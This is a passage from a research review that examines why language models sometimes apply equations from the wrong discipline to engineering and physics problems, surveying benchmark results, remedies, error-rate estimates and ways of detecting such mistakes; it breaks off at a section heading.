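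The two models made opposite mistakes. When only the general model was wrong, it had missed jargon in 196 of 197 cases. When only the medical model was wrong, it had mistaken an ordinary term for jargon in 367 of 368 cases. The medical model was also more confident in these mistakes. More training in the right field may therefore make a model too likely to read ordinary words as terms from that field. However, Keng and Sun tested small models on a yes-or-no question, and mislabeling a word is a much smaller mistake than using the wrong equation.

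*On the Use of LLMs for Specialised Terminology* (2026) reports that a model mistranslated the technical term "cycling" into French as *recyclage*, which means recycling. This is a single example, so it gives no error rate.

### Ambiguous abbreviations

Abbreviations are an extreme case of words with several meanings, because the letters give little help. In medical records, "CP" can stand for chest pain, cerebral palsy or cleft palate, according to *No BLT*. How common each meaning is can matter as much as the number of meanings. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) gives the example of "CCS", which can mean a heart-disease score or cubic centimetres, but refers to the score in fewer than 1 in 1,000 mentions. Even if the surrounding words raised the odds of the score over cubic centimetres 100-fold, cubic centimetres would still be about ten times as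 likely.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, measured how frequencies in training data affect the way language models interpret clinical abbreviations. They asked models to write out in full the abbreviations in 5,887 extracts from clinical notes, which contained 59 abbreviations with 147 meanings in total. They also estimated how often each abbreviation appeared alongside each meaning in the models' training data.

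Models were more accurate on the meanings that were more common in training, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. The researchers calculated these after using GPT-4o to filter out documents where the letters meant something else, such as "CA" for California instead of cancer. Without the filtering, the correlations were lower, at 0.44 to 0.66. For a trigger word such as "injection", it would likewise be more useful to count how often the word appears in a particular sense than how often it appears overall.

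The correlation fits the idea that common meanings overshadow rare ones, but a model may also fail on a rare meaning because it never learned it. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appeared 10,766 times in one hospital's notes but about 12 times in one of the training datasets, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet got it wrong. Larger models also did better. In the original LLaMA family, whose models all trained on the same data, accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. The size law for overshadowing predicts the opposite, though Jia and colleagues measured accuracy on many abbreviations rather than competition between two known patterns.

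Engineering has the same problem. To a refrigeration engineer, "DX" means direct expansion, a type of cooling circuit. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) tested a question about a building's heating and cooling system that contained 17 abbreviations, with and without a glossary. The results were consistent with definitions reducing errors, but the glossary sometimes made answers less direct. Examples in the prompt can also affect which meaning a model uses. *DACE For Railway Acronym Disambiguation* (2025) warns that unbalanced prompts make a model more likely to default to an abbreviation's most common meaning, and recommends deliberately including rare meanings.

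Unlike most of these abbreviations, "porous" and "injection" keep much the same basic meaning across fields. A porous wall and porous soil both have holes that let fluid through. GLM-5 could have interpreted both words correctly and still associated them with the wrong equation, so choosing the right meanings would not rule out a domain hallucination.

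## Whether missing knowledge of the right field is the cause

A model may also choose a wrong equation because it has learned too little about the right field. Zheng and colleagues offer this explanation alongside the one about trigger words. They suggest that well-known formulas appear often in public textbooks and lecture notes, while specialist ones appear mainly in graduate-level references, which make up little of a model's training text. They support this with scores by topic and five attempts to improve the models' answers. This evidence covers wrong equations in general, because they do not report domain hallucination separately.

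### Scores by topic

GPT-5.2 had an average rubric score of 93.1 on Newtonian theory and 91.1 on shock waves, but only 12.0 on viscous interaction. At hypersonic speeds, the boundary layer can become thick enough to push the air outside it away from the surface. This raises the pressure, which in turn changes the boundary layer. A standard measure of the effect is

χ = M³√(C/Re)

where M is the Mach number, Re is the Reynolds number, which compares the flow's inertia with its viscosity, and C accounts for the different density and viscosity of the air near the wall. At Mach 10, with a Reynolds number of one million and C equal to 1, χ is 1,000/1,000 = 1. The benchmark's problems on this topic need only algebra of this kind, so difficult mathematics is unlikely to explain a score of 12. A lack of training text is more plausible.

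However, Zheng and colleagues did not measure how much text exists on each topic. Public text alone also cannot explain why GPT-5.2 scored 100 on radiation and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 60.4, since their developers could use much the same textbooks. GLM-5 did worst on a different topic, scoring 10.0 on nonequilibrium flow, in which chemical reactions lag behind changes in the gas. Several topics have only 30 problems, and Zheng and colleagues warn that the averages for these topics are uncertain.

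Researchers could count the training texts on viscous interaction and Newtonian theory and check whether the counts predict the scores. Nitarach, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul (2026) ran a similar search in *Formula-One Prompting*, comparing how often equations, code and step-by-step explanations appear in 81.7 trillion tokens of training text.

### Lacking an equation or failing to use it

The wall-injection problem needs only conservation of mass. GLM-5 did well on the benchmark as a whole, so it had almost certainly learned that principle. It may have lacked the narrower link between gas leaving a heat shield and a mass balance at the surface. If few training texts make that link, the model could default to a more common one between porous materials and Darcy's law. Sparse training data would then be a cause of overshadowing rather than an alternative explanation.

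Models often fail to use facts that they can state. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions, each fitting two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. The model had to pick the right scientist, and two separate questions tested whether it knew the relevant fact about each one.

With its higher thinking setting, GPT-5.2 picked the wrong scientist 300 times. It had answered both separate questions correctly in 159 of these cases, only one in 133, and neither in 8. But it made no errors when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. Supplying knowledge can therefore fix an error even when the model already has that knowledge, so it is hard to infer the cause of an error from what fixes it.

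Some of their other questions need no specialist knowledge. Many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday choices with a similar trap, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.8% of the time. In the wall-injection error too, a familiar cue could be outweighing a simple requirement.

Alternatively, a model may have stored a fact but be unable to recall it easily. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested storage by giving models the Wikipedia text that led up to a fact and asking for the fact. It tested recall with questions that did not include that text. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results without thinking, in percent.

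| | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Most-viewed fifth of pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5 | 99.5 |
| Stored facts recalled | 63.3 | 84.6 |

Rarity affected recall much more than it affected storage. Thinking before answering raised recall of the rare facts by 20.1 percentage points, even though it added no new information. Equations from specialist textbooks may be much rarer than facts on little-read Wikipedia pages, so models may have stored fewer of these equations. *RPDR* (2026) cites research in which models confused rare facts with more popular ones. Substituting Darcy's law for the wall balance would be a similar mistake.

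A little evidence comes from hypersonics itself. *AeroTherm-GPT* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 answered 28 of 30 knowledge questions correctly but only 4 of 6 formula tasks. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 30 questions and 5 of the 6 tasks. It failed on a standard relation for oblique shocks, one of the best-documented topics in the field. Six tasks are too few for a reliable comparison, but DeepSeek-R1's failure is still one example of a model misusing a formula from a field it knew well.

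### What five remedies changed

Zheng and colleagues tested five remedies. If the errors disappear when a remedy supplies knowledge, that is only weak evidence that the knowledge was missing, as the experiment with the scientists shows. The table gives the gains for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose formula-selection score started at about 1.6 out of 2.

| Remedy | Gain in formula selection (0 to 2) | Gain in rubric score (0 to 100) |
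|---|---|---|
| Calculator | None | 2.7 |
| One-page formula sheet | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| Seven-step protocol | 0.02 | 7.2 |
| Equation retrieval | Not reported | 7.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.26 | 9.7 |

In the calculator test, the model wrote out each numerical expression and a Python program calculated the result. Formula selection did not change for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2. This rules out arithmetic as the reason for choosing wrong equations, but it is equally compatible with missing knowledge and with misreading the problem.

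The formula sheet listed the 20 formulas that the benchmark uses most often. It raised formula selection scores by 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.05 for GPT-5.2. Zheng and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that Sonnet had larger gaps in its knowledge, but GPT-5.2 started at 1.86 and had less room to improve. Each model recovered about a third of the marks it had been losing on this criterion. The sheet also added many terms from the right field to the prompt, which could have steered the models toward that field even if they already knew the formulas. Testing a sheet that described the topics without equations would help separate this effect from that of supplying missing formulas.

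#### The seven-step protocol

The protocol is a set of instructions with no equations. The model first states the flow regime, then chooses a formula and explains why it applies. It then lists the given values, checks the units, calculates, checks that the result is plausible and interprets it.

Scores for formula selection barely changed, rising from 1.62 to 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.71 to 1.73 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Most of the improvement was in other areas, such as stating assumptions, where Sonnet's score rose from 0.92 to 1.61. The steps closely follow the marking criteria, so some of this gain may come from telling the model what the judge scores.

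This result favours missing knowledge as the cause, since a model that only needed to examine the problem more carefully should have chosen better formulas. Zheng and colleagues argue that no protocol can produce the Fay–Riddell correlation, a standard formula for heating at a vehicle's nose, if the model has never learned it. But asking for the flow regime assumes that the problem is about fluid flow. A model that had mistaken a heat shield for soil could describe slow seepage, justify Darcy's law for it and complete all seven steps. A first step that asked for the discipline and the physical setting would better test whether the model had misread the problem.

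Similar instructions have improved accuracy elsewhere. Nitarach and colleagues asked five reasoning models to write down the governing equations before solving problems in finance, physics, cryptography and competition mathematics. Accuracy was on average 5.76 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. This suggests that models can fail to use equations available to them, but the gain was in final answers and may not have come from better equations.

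#### Fine-tuning on look-alike problems

For fine-tuning, Zheng and colleagues created as many as three new examples from each training problem. Some moved the same situation into a neighbouring regime, and others required the model to say that the usual formula did not apply. A third kind resembled problems solved with one family of formulas but needed a formula from another.

The largest gains were in the weakest topics. The rubric score rose from 18.3 to 46.5 on viscous interaction and from 24.7 to 46.4 on nonequilibrium flow, but only from 78.2 to 81.4 on Newtonian theory. This is partly because weak topics have more room to improve, but fine-tuning also recovered a larger share of their missing marks, 35% on viscous interaction and 29% on nonequilibrium flow, compared with 15% on Newtonian theory.

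This is the paper's best evidence for missing knowledge. But the look-alike problems also train a model to ignore misleading wording, and Zheng and colleagues did not test the three kinds of example separately. If the look-alikes alone produced most of the gain, misreading would be the better explanation.

The experiment itself also raises doubts. The paper describes a test set drawn from textbook chapters excluded from training, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on that set before fine-tuning is 71.8, the same as its score on all 420 problems. The test may therefore have included training problems, which would inflate the gain. Zheng and colleagues also do not explain how they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. The fine-tuning guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, lists the much older Claude 3 Haiku among the models customers can fine-tune.

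### Retrieving equations from the right field

Equation retrieval had the most direct effect on hallucination. Zheng and colleagues built a collection of 847 equations, with notes on when each applies. Software found the entries closest to each problem and added them to the prompt. The researchers instructed the model to choose from these equations and justify its choice. Hallucination errors fell by 38% for GPT-5.2, 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 71% for Gemini 3 Flash, but these figures combine domain hallucination with context hallucination and other errors.

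The test was unusually favourable to the remedy. All three sources for the equations were about hypersonic flow, and one of them, Anderson's textbook, also supplied the questions, so the search was very unlikely to return a groundwater equation. A model that followed the instruction to choose from the list would avoid Darcy's law whether it had lacked the right equation or misread the problem. The reduction therefore shows that the remedy can work, but it is little evidence about the cause.

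If a company's library covers many fields, the search could make the same mistake as the model. Zheng and colleagues' software combined two search methods. The first, BM25, matches words and gives rarer words more weight. The second converts texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and looks for similar lists.

Suppose a library has 10,000 entries, of which 2,000 contain "flow" and 50 contain "porous". BM25 would give "flow" a weight of about 1.6 and "porous" about 5.3. If most of the "porous" entries were about groundwater, the search would probably put Darcy's law near the top. The model would then see the wrong equation in a list it had been told to trust.

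Matching by meaning does not necessarily solve this. In an example from *RaDeR* (2025), two search models had to find the theorem for a problem about a graph, a network of points and links. The right theorem depended on the graph having no loops, but both models matched its hierarchical structure instead and returned the wrong one. *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026) warns that two mathematics problems with almost identical wording can need different techniques.

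Retrieval does not always help a strong model either. In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (2026), a model solved 95.9% of 1,000 mathematics problems without retrieved notes on reasoning, and between 94.8% and 95.5% with them, depending on the search method. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues' software also prioritized equations for the right speed and temperature range, which may prevent some bad matches.

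### Warning about the wrong formula or supplying the right one

The closest controlled experiment concerns regime errors, in which a model uses a formula under conditions where it doesn't hold. Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, wrote problems about 72 physical processes, mostly in atmospheric science. In one problem, a model has to calculate how much snow melts. The standard formula divides the heat supplied by the heat needed to melt each unit of snow, which works if the snow is already at 0 °C. Colder snow must warm up first, so in one case the standard formula gives 38.9 mm of melt when the right answer is 28.2 mm.

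Each problem had four versions. The standard formula worked in the first but not in the second. The third added a warning that the usual treatment was invalid, and the fourth stated the right formula. Across 16 set-ups of open models, accuracy was 13 to 57 percentage points lower on the second version than on the first. The warning recovered only 0.7 to 8.4 points, while the right formula closed most of the gap.

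DeepSeek V4 Flash sometimes used the standard formula even after correctly judging that it did not apply. Its wrong answers matched that formula's result 53% of the time when it had rejected the formula and 52% when it had accepted it. This suggests that regime errors come more from lacking access to the right formula than from misreading the problem.

Two other results show that a model's access to the right formula depends on more than what it has learned. On 17 of the processes, a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 23% to 54%. Providing only the right formula raised it to 97%, so much of the difficulty lay in choosing from the handbook. On a separate set of 46 regime problems, GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% with thinking off, while every leading model that used thinking scored between 97% and 99%. Thinking adds no new training text, so GPT-5.5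 must have been able to recall or derive most of the formulas it had failed to use.

A training experiment found a similar difference between having a formula and using it. Ran and colleagues chose 17 processes that Qwen3-8B, a small model, rarely got right. When they included one to four worked examples before reinforcement learning, the model's final accuracy was 61 points higher than with none. Stating the formula in a sentence instead had no clear effect. If the same is true of heat shields, more exposure to equations may help less than practice in applying them.

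A model can derive the wall balance in a few lines, which it can't do for many of these formulas. A warning that the problem is not about flow through soil might therefore work better than the warnings in this experiment did.

### How to separate the two causes

Missing knowledge is the more likely explanation for the low scores on viscous interaction and nonequilibrium flow, where fine-tuning helped most and the protocol had little overall effect on formulas. It is a weaker explanation for GLM-5's answer to the wall-injection problem, which needs only a basic principle. A gap in heat-shield knowledge also does not by itself explain why the model brought in a soil foundation. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering reasoning, distinguishes between framing a problem wrongly and setting it up correctly but using the wrong equation. GLM-5's answer fits the first category, although the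 model may have chosen the wrong equation first, which then led it to the wrong setting.

An experiment could separate the causes by giving GLM-5 three prompts, each many times. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Prompt | If knowledge is missing | If the problem is misread |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about how ṁ_w, ρ_w and v_w are related | Usually wrong | Usually right |
| The original problem, with a sentence explaining that it concerns gas above a heat shield | Usually wrong | Usually right |
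| The original problem, with the equation | Usually right | Usually right |

The third prompt cannot distinguish between the explanations because it supplies the knowledge that may be missing. The formula sheet and equation retrieval have the same weakness. The second prompt must describe the setting without mentioning a mass balance, or it would supply that knowledge too. If GLM-5 answered the direct question correctly but still failed with the second prompt, the likely cause would be poor recall.

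*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) uses a related design, in which models solve problems with and without the necessary concepts. It also compares the concepts in each model's reasoning with a standard list. The same comparison on GLM-5's answers would show whether it had used the mass balance or only copied the final equation from the prompt.

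## How often it happens, and whether current models still do it

There appears to be no published rate for domain hallucination alone. The closest figure, from Zheng and colleagues, counts domain and context hallucination together. Other researchers have sorted models' wrong answers in engineering and physics by hand, but their categories mix use of the wrong discipline with other mistakes.

### The one direct figure

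In TPS-CalcBench, the judge tagged the major errors in each answer. Zheng and colleagues report that hallucination, including domain and context hallucination, made up about 14% of these tags. Wrong formula selection made up about 18%, and missing derivations and domain mismatch about 9% each.

These are shares of tags, not of answers, and the paper does not give the number of tags. If the judge attached 200 tags to 1,000 answers, 28 of the tags would be for hallucination, so it would affect at most 2.8% of the answers. If the judge attached 1,000 tags to the same answers, hallucination could affect up to 14% of them.

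The 14% also combines domain hallucination with context hallucination. Zheng and colleagues describe this group as fabricated laws and constants. That would exclude Darcy's law, which is a real law, yet they gave GLM-5's answer a tag from this group. Some answers from the wrong discipline may also be in the 9% tagged as domain mismatch. Domain hallucination could therefore be a tiny share of the tags or, if it accounts for both groups, as much as 23%.

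Many answers have no tags because the judge's replies hit a length limit. The software could then recover only the overall score, so even a very poor answer could have an empty list of errors. For the six models with published counts, the judge was cut off in 910 of its 2,320 replies (39%). The share was 43% for GLM-5 but only 22% for Gemini 3 Flash, the weakest of the six. Gemini's errors are therefore overrepresented in the tags, which may make hallucination look more common than it is in stronger models.

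Faulty problems do not seem to be the main source of these errors. Zheng and colleagues also tested an earlier set of 810 problems, some with missing or garbled values. Hallucination was less frequent on the cleaner set, by 0.8 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 1.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Errors in reading the given values fell more, by 3.1 and 4.2 points. Without the starting rates, however, we can't tell whether 0.8 points was a small part of GPT-5.2's hallucinations or most of them.

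### An upper limit from the other scores

The formula-selection scores give a rough upper limit on how common domain hallucination was. An answer built on another discipline's equation should score 0 out of 2, as GLM-5's did. GLM-5 averaged 1.81, which is 0.19 points below the maximum. Each zero loses 2 points, so at most 0.19/2 = 9.5% of its answers can have scored zero.

The table shows the same calculation for other models. The last column is a separate check, since an equation from the wrong field would rarely give a number close to the right one.

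| Model | Average formula-selection score | Most answers that could have scored 0 (%) | Final number missing or at least 50% off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.86 | 7 | 9.3 |
| GLM-5 | 1.81 | 9.5 | 9.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.75 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.72 | 14 | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.72 | 14 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.11 | 44.5 | 52.1 |

The formula-selection averages can include only answers for which the judge's reply was complete. GLM-5 had 240 such answers, and at most about 23 of them could have scored zero.

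The true number of domain hallucinations is probably much lower. Regime errors can also score zero, as GPT-5.2's proof of the Mach number principle did, and so can formulas from a neighbouring sub-field. A model may also lose single points for partly correct choices. If half of GLM-5's lost points came from scores of 1, the upper limit would fall below 5%.

### Whether stronger models are less prone to it

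Zheng and colleagues write that the severity of hallucination is unrelated to how strong a model is, and that hallucination is most frequent in the low and middle tiers. Both could be true, because a strong model might make this mistake rarely but severely.

According to the paper, GPT-5.2 sometimes uses formulas from the wrong regime, while weaker models make up whole families of equations. That would be a difference in severity, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from two case studies. The worst answer came from GLM-5, which ranked third.

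The claim about frequency is more plausible, because Gemini 3 Flash chose wrong equations far more often than GPT-5.2. However, the paper does not give a hallucination rate for each model, only the percentage by which retrieval reduced the errors. A 71% reduction could mean a fall from 100 errors to 29 or from 7 to 2.

Models did not consistently score lower on the benchmark's 80 problems that combine topics, where more confusion between fields might be expected. GPT-5.2 had an average rubric score of 77.4 on these problems, its lowest for any difficulty level. But GPT-5.1 scored higher on them (86.2) than on problems that need a single formula (81.0), as did GLM-4.7 (82.1 and 78.0). All the topics belong to hypersonic flow, so the scores do not show what happens when a problem combines separate disciplines.

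### Wrong answers in engineering

The 2026 version of *EngTrace* has better evidence on newer models. It covers chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering with 150 templates, which are programs that generate a problem and its worked solution. Each of eleven models answered 15 problems generated from every template.

Engineers then classified 137 wrong answers from four of the models, with three experts reading each answer. Each expert chose the first category that applied from a list ordered from the most fundamental fault to the least. The table shows the label that at least two of the three experts chose.

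| Label | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemma 4 26B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Setup or assumption | 3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Formula or principle | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Sign or direction | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Calculation | 12 | 29 | 28 | 18 |
| No error | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 39 | 39 | 40 |

All three hallucinations came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model with the lowest accuracy of the eleven. It scored 80.8% on the whole benchmark, so if the sample is typical, it hallucinated in a little over 1% of its answers.

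Experts might not have labeled a domain hallucination as "hallucination". They might have filed GLM-5's soil foundation under "setup", or Darcy's law under "formula". The "hallucination" label could also include an invented material property in an otherwise suitable solution. The safest upper limit combines the top three rows, which gives 5 of Claude Sonnet 5's 19 wrong answers. Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% overall, so these three kinds of error together would affect only about 3 in every 1,000 of its answers.

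Sonnet 5 may still produce hallucinations, even though none appeared among its 19 wrong answers. If hallucinations made up 15% of its wrong answers, a sample of 19 would contain none about one time in twenty. Even at that rate, they would affect only about 2 in every 1,000 of its answers.

These problems may also be easier to place in a field than the wall-injection problem, since they resemble exam questions and the benchmark does not include aerospace engineering. Hallucination, setup and formula errors made up 8% of the experts' labels on easy problems, but 33% on intermediate ones and 34% on advanced ones. Models could therefore make more of these errors on a benchmark of graduate-level heat-shield calculations.

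Two other results suggest that the stronger models in *EngTrace* rarely lack the right equation. When the researchers supplied the governing equations for 405 problems, Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy rose only from 98.0% to 98.9%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell slightly. Only gpt-oss-20b clearly improved, from 81.0% to 87.8%. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.4 mini far more, raising its accuracy on the full benchmark from 85.2% to 96.9%. The experts read answers it gave without reasoning first, so their counts may overstate the errors it would make when it does.

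### Wrong answers in Olympiad physics

Errors in choosing a physical law look much more common in competition physics. In *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026), one person with graduate-level physics training sorted 100 wrong or partly wrong answers by Claude Sonnet 4.5, drawn at random from 354.

| Type of error | Answers |
|---|---|
| Answered a neighbouring part of the question | 30 |
| Wrong or missing physical model | 22 |
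| Calculation slip | 16 |
| Reasoned about an unrelated problem in the same prompt | 10 |
| Right approach with an arithmetic slip | 8 |
| Gave a formula instead of a number, or the reverse | 7 |
| Wrong order of magnitude | 5 |

The listed counts add up to 98, although Yang gives the total as 100. The full set had 692 problems, so a 22% rate among 354 faulty answers suggests that about 11% of Sonnet 4.5's answers overall had a wrong or missing physical model.

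This category would include an equation from another discipline, but it also covers wrong geometry and solutions that leave out a crucial effect. A falling-body calculation that ignored air resistance could count. The test left out the problems' diagrams, so the model may sometimes have had to guess the physical setup.

In the ten answers about an unrelated problem, the model took that problem from text already in its prompt, whereas GLM-5's soil foundation was apparently not in its prompt. These ten answers resemble domain hallucination more than the 30 answers to a neighbouring part do, but both groups show that a model can often produce irrelevant physics by answering the wrong question, without confusing one field with another.

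*PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar analysis for a harder set of 11,586 problems, taken from the practice materials of students who had won physics competitions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 28.1% correctly. In a random sample of 100 of its wrong answers, 25% had errors of physical law and 31% came from misreading the setup or stated conditions. Another 18% had algebra mistakes, 13% were incomplete, 8% had errors involving geometry or diagrams, and 6% had numerical slips. The shares total 101%, and the paper does not state who assigned the labels.

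If the sample is typical, about 18% of all Opus 4.6 answers contained errors of physical law. This category covers both choosing an unsuitable principle and using a law outside the conditions where it holds, so it includes regime errors as well as both kinds of hallucination discussed here.

In one published example, Opus used a familiar law in place of the right one from the same topic. It was asked to prove that the peak of a black body's radiation spectrum grows with the fifth power of temperature. Opus applied the Stefan–Boltzmann law, under which the total energy density grows with the fourth power, and concluded that the peak must do the same. If the temperature doubles, the total becomes 16 times as large but the peak becomes 32 times as large, because the spectrum also shifts to shorter wavelengths.

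Xu and colleagues classify this as a misreading of the setup, but a reader could equally call it a wrong choice of law, so their counts for these two categories are less certain than the percentages make them look. Either way, the model stayed within thermal physics. Opus also stayed in the right discipline in the paper's other examples of its errors, such as a satellite problem that it answered with faulty orbital mechanics. These few examples are not enough to estimate how often a model leaves the discipline entirely.

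Access to a Python interpreter raised Opus 4.6's accuracy by 15 percentage points on 400 of the problems. An interpreter can fix algebra and arithmetic but should do little for a model that has chosen the wrong law. Execution errors may therefore matter more than the sample of 100 suggests, though the 400 problems included a larger share with numerical answers or equations.

Stronger models also tended to get further before making a mistake. Opus 4.6 made its first error at step 2.48 of its solution on average, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, failed at the first step in 96.8% of cases. A model usually commits to a field near the start, so stronger models may be choosing the wrong field less often. But a model can also fail at the first step because it misread the diagram, and Xu and colleagues did not separate these two causes.

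### How well strong models recognise and solve problems

Kortemeyer found that GPT-5 grouped exam problems by solution method, as the experts in Chi and colleagues' study did. This is more direct evidence about how the model classifies problems. But being told to sort problems makes a model consider what kind each one is, which a request for a solution does not.

GPT-5.4 with reasoning scored 99.7% on full solutions to 450 of the *EngTrace* problems, so it could have gotten only one or two answers completely wrong for any reason. A model that often confused disciplines could not have scored this high, but 450 problems are too few to reveal a mistake that occurs once in several thousand answers.

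Some apparent errors are marking errors. In *EngTrace*, a majority of the experts found no error in 7 of the 137 answers that the software had marked wrong. In a separate check, experts read answers marked incorrect and judged the answer correct in 8 of 86 readings. Marking errors matter more as models improve. If a model gets 1% of answers wrong and another 0.5% are correct but marked wrong, a third of its apparent errors are not real.

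### Consistency across repeated tries and variants

A model with a high average score can still be unreliable on particular problems, so one correct answer doesn't prove that it can reliably solve that kind of problem. In *EngTrace*, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 98.7% overall but solved all 15 versions of only 86.7% of the templates. GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning scored 96.9% overall and solved all versions of 72.0%. If Claude's errors had fallen at random, it would have solved all versions of about 82% of the templates (0.987¹⁵). Its higher actual figure suggests that its errors cluster in certain problems.

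Slips in carrying out a derivation are a more likely explanation for most of this inconsistency than choosing different equations. In 58 of the templates, all 15 versions follow the same derivation and only the numbers change, yet the five most accurate models still solved some versions but not others in 7% to 34% of these templates. A model that has used the right derivation on one version can evidently produce it. The experts also found that most wrong answers were calculation errors.

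The researchers also reworded 275 problems, keeping every number, unit and symbol. No model's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. The largest changes were a fall of 3.6 percentage points for Qwen3-235B and a rise of 2.5 points for Muse Glimmer 30B. If ordinary wording often pushed these models towards the wrong equation, rewording should have changed more answers. But the new versions did not deliberately swap technical terms that several fields share, so an unusually misleading word could still lead a model to the wrong equation.

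### What is known about late-2026 models

Domain hallucination is probably rare in the strongest current models when a problem is complete and its field is clear. The main evidence is GPT-5.4's near-perfect score in *EngTrace* and Claude Sonnet 5's small number of conceptual errors. Neither model is among the most capable now available, so extending these results to the newest models is an inference.

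These studies do not show precisely how often domain hallucination happens. None of them separately counted equations borrowed from the wrong discipline in Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and the models in Zheng and colleagues' ranking are several generations old. There appears to be no published test of whether newer models still treat the wall-injection problem as one about soil.

Measuring a rare error takes many answers. If 3,000 independent answers contained no domain hallucinations, the true rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000. Running all 420 TPS-CalcBench problems ten times would give 4,200 answers, but ten attempts at the same problem are not independent, so the result would be less certain than one from 4,200 independent answers.

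An average over ordinary problems would also hide individual problems that often trigger the error. A model might make the error in 1 in 10,000 answers overall and still use Darcy's law in a third of its answers to one problem. To measure how much the wording contributes, researchers would need to run the rewording test proposed for the wall-injection problem on a second set of problems, chosen for their potentially misleading words. They would still need the ordinary problems to estimate how often users are likely to encounter the error.

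## Ways of detecting an answer from the wrong field

The automated judge in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark had a correct solution to compare with when it detected GLM-5's domain hallucination. An engineer with a new problem has no such solution, but can still check the written answer, reword the prompt to see whether the equation changes, or look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output and internal activity. Researchers developed most of these methods for factual errors, so their usefulness for detecting equations from the wrong field is largely inferred.

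### Checks on the written solution

#### Units

A unit check replaces each quantity in an equation with its units to see whether the two sides match. The correct answer to the wall-injection problem passes, because ρ_w v_w has units of (kg/m³) × (m/s) = kg/(m²·s), the same as ṁ_w.

A unit check catches the orifice equation in Claude Opus 4.5's answer because the equation gives a flow in kg/s, but it does so partly by luck. If Opus had left out the area A to get the flow per square metre of hole, the units would have matched and the equation would still have been wrong for this problem.

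A unit check can catch an equation borrowed from the wrong field only when the equation gives a different kind of quantity from the one in the problem. Darcy's law, for example, passes a unit check for the velocity v_w. Permeability κ is in m², viscosity μ in kg/(m·s) and the pressure gradient ∇P in kg/(m²·s²), so (κ/μ)∇P is in metres per second, the right unit for v_w.

Zheng and colleagues' scoring software has a narrower check, which compares the unit of the final number with the unit in the reference. This check can't be used on a derivation such as L4_0015, which has no such unit to compare. Even GPT-5.2 gave the right unit for only 87.6% of the 420 problems, counting missing answers as failures. Its failure rate of 12.4% is above the upper limit of 7% for its domain hallucinations, so many of the failures must have other causes.

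#### Quantities and objects that the problem never supplied

Another check is to list the quantities in the solution's final equation and cross off those in the problem, which leaves the quantities the solution introduced. Quantities that cancel along the way should be ignored, since the correct derivation also introduces one, the area of the imaginary box. The table shows the results of both checks for the three answers, along with any physical objects in each answer that the problem does not mention.

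| | Wall balance (GPT-5.2) | Orifice equation (Opus) | Darcy's law (GLM-5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Unsupplied quantities | None | C_d, A, ΔP | κ, μ, ∇P |
| Unsupplied objects | None | Injector hole | Soil foundation |

The search for quantities flags both wrong answers, but it would also flag many correct ones. One of the benchmark's problems, about a laminar boundary layer on a flat plate, gives five values: the Mach number, the air's temperature and pressure, the wall temperature and the distance along the plate. One of the quantities to find is the Reynolds number, which depends on the air's viscosity. Viscosity is not given, so an engineer has to look it up or estimate it from the temperature, and a strict search would flag this necessary step.

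A looser rule could allow any property of a material in the problem. It would accept the viscosity of air, but it would also accept the permeability of a porous wall if the problem mentions one. Searching for objects is better suited to domain hallucination because it picks out the soil foundation, though it would not have flagged GLM-5's answer if the answer had ended after the first equation.

Testing an extreme case can also show that an equation comes from the wrong field. A heat shield with no pores can still give off gas as its surface vaporizes. Its permeability is zero, so Darcy's law predicts no outflow, while the surface mass balance ρ_w v_w = ṁ_w still holds. However, the person checking has to know enough about heat shields to think of that case.

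### How the automated judge marks reasoning

Zheng and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the judge. They gave it the problem, the reference solution, the model's answer and a marking guide with examples for every mark on each criterion. They told it to mark as an aerospace engineering professor would, justify each mark briefly and tag major errors. Formula selection counts for only 20 of the 100 points, so an answer with the wrong equation and full marks for everything else would score 80, about the same as GLM-5's average on the whole benchmark. A wrong equation usually loses marks on other criteria too, but it still helps to read the formula-selection score separately when looking for domain hallucinations.

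#### Agreement with a human expert

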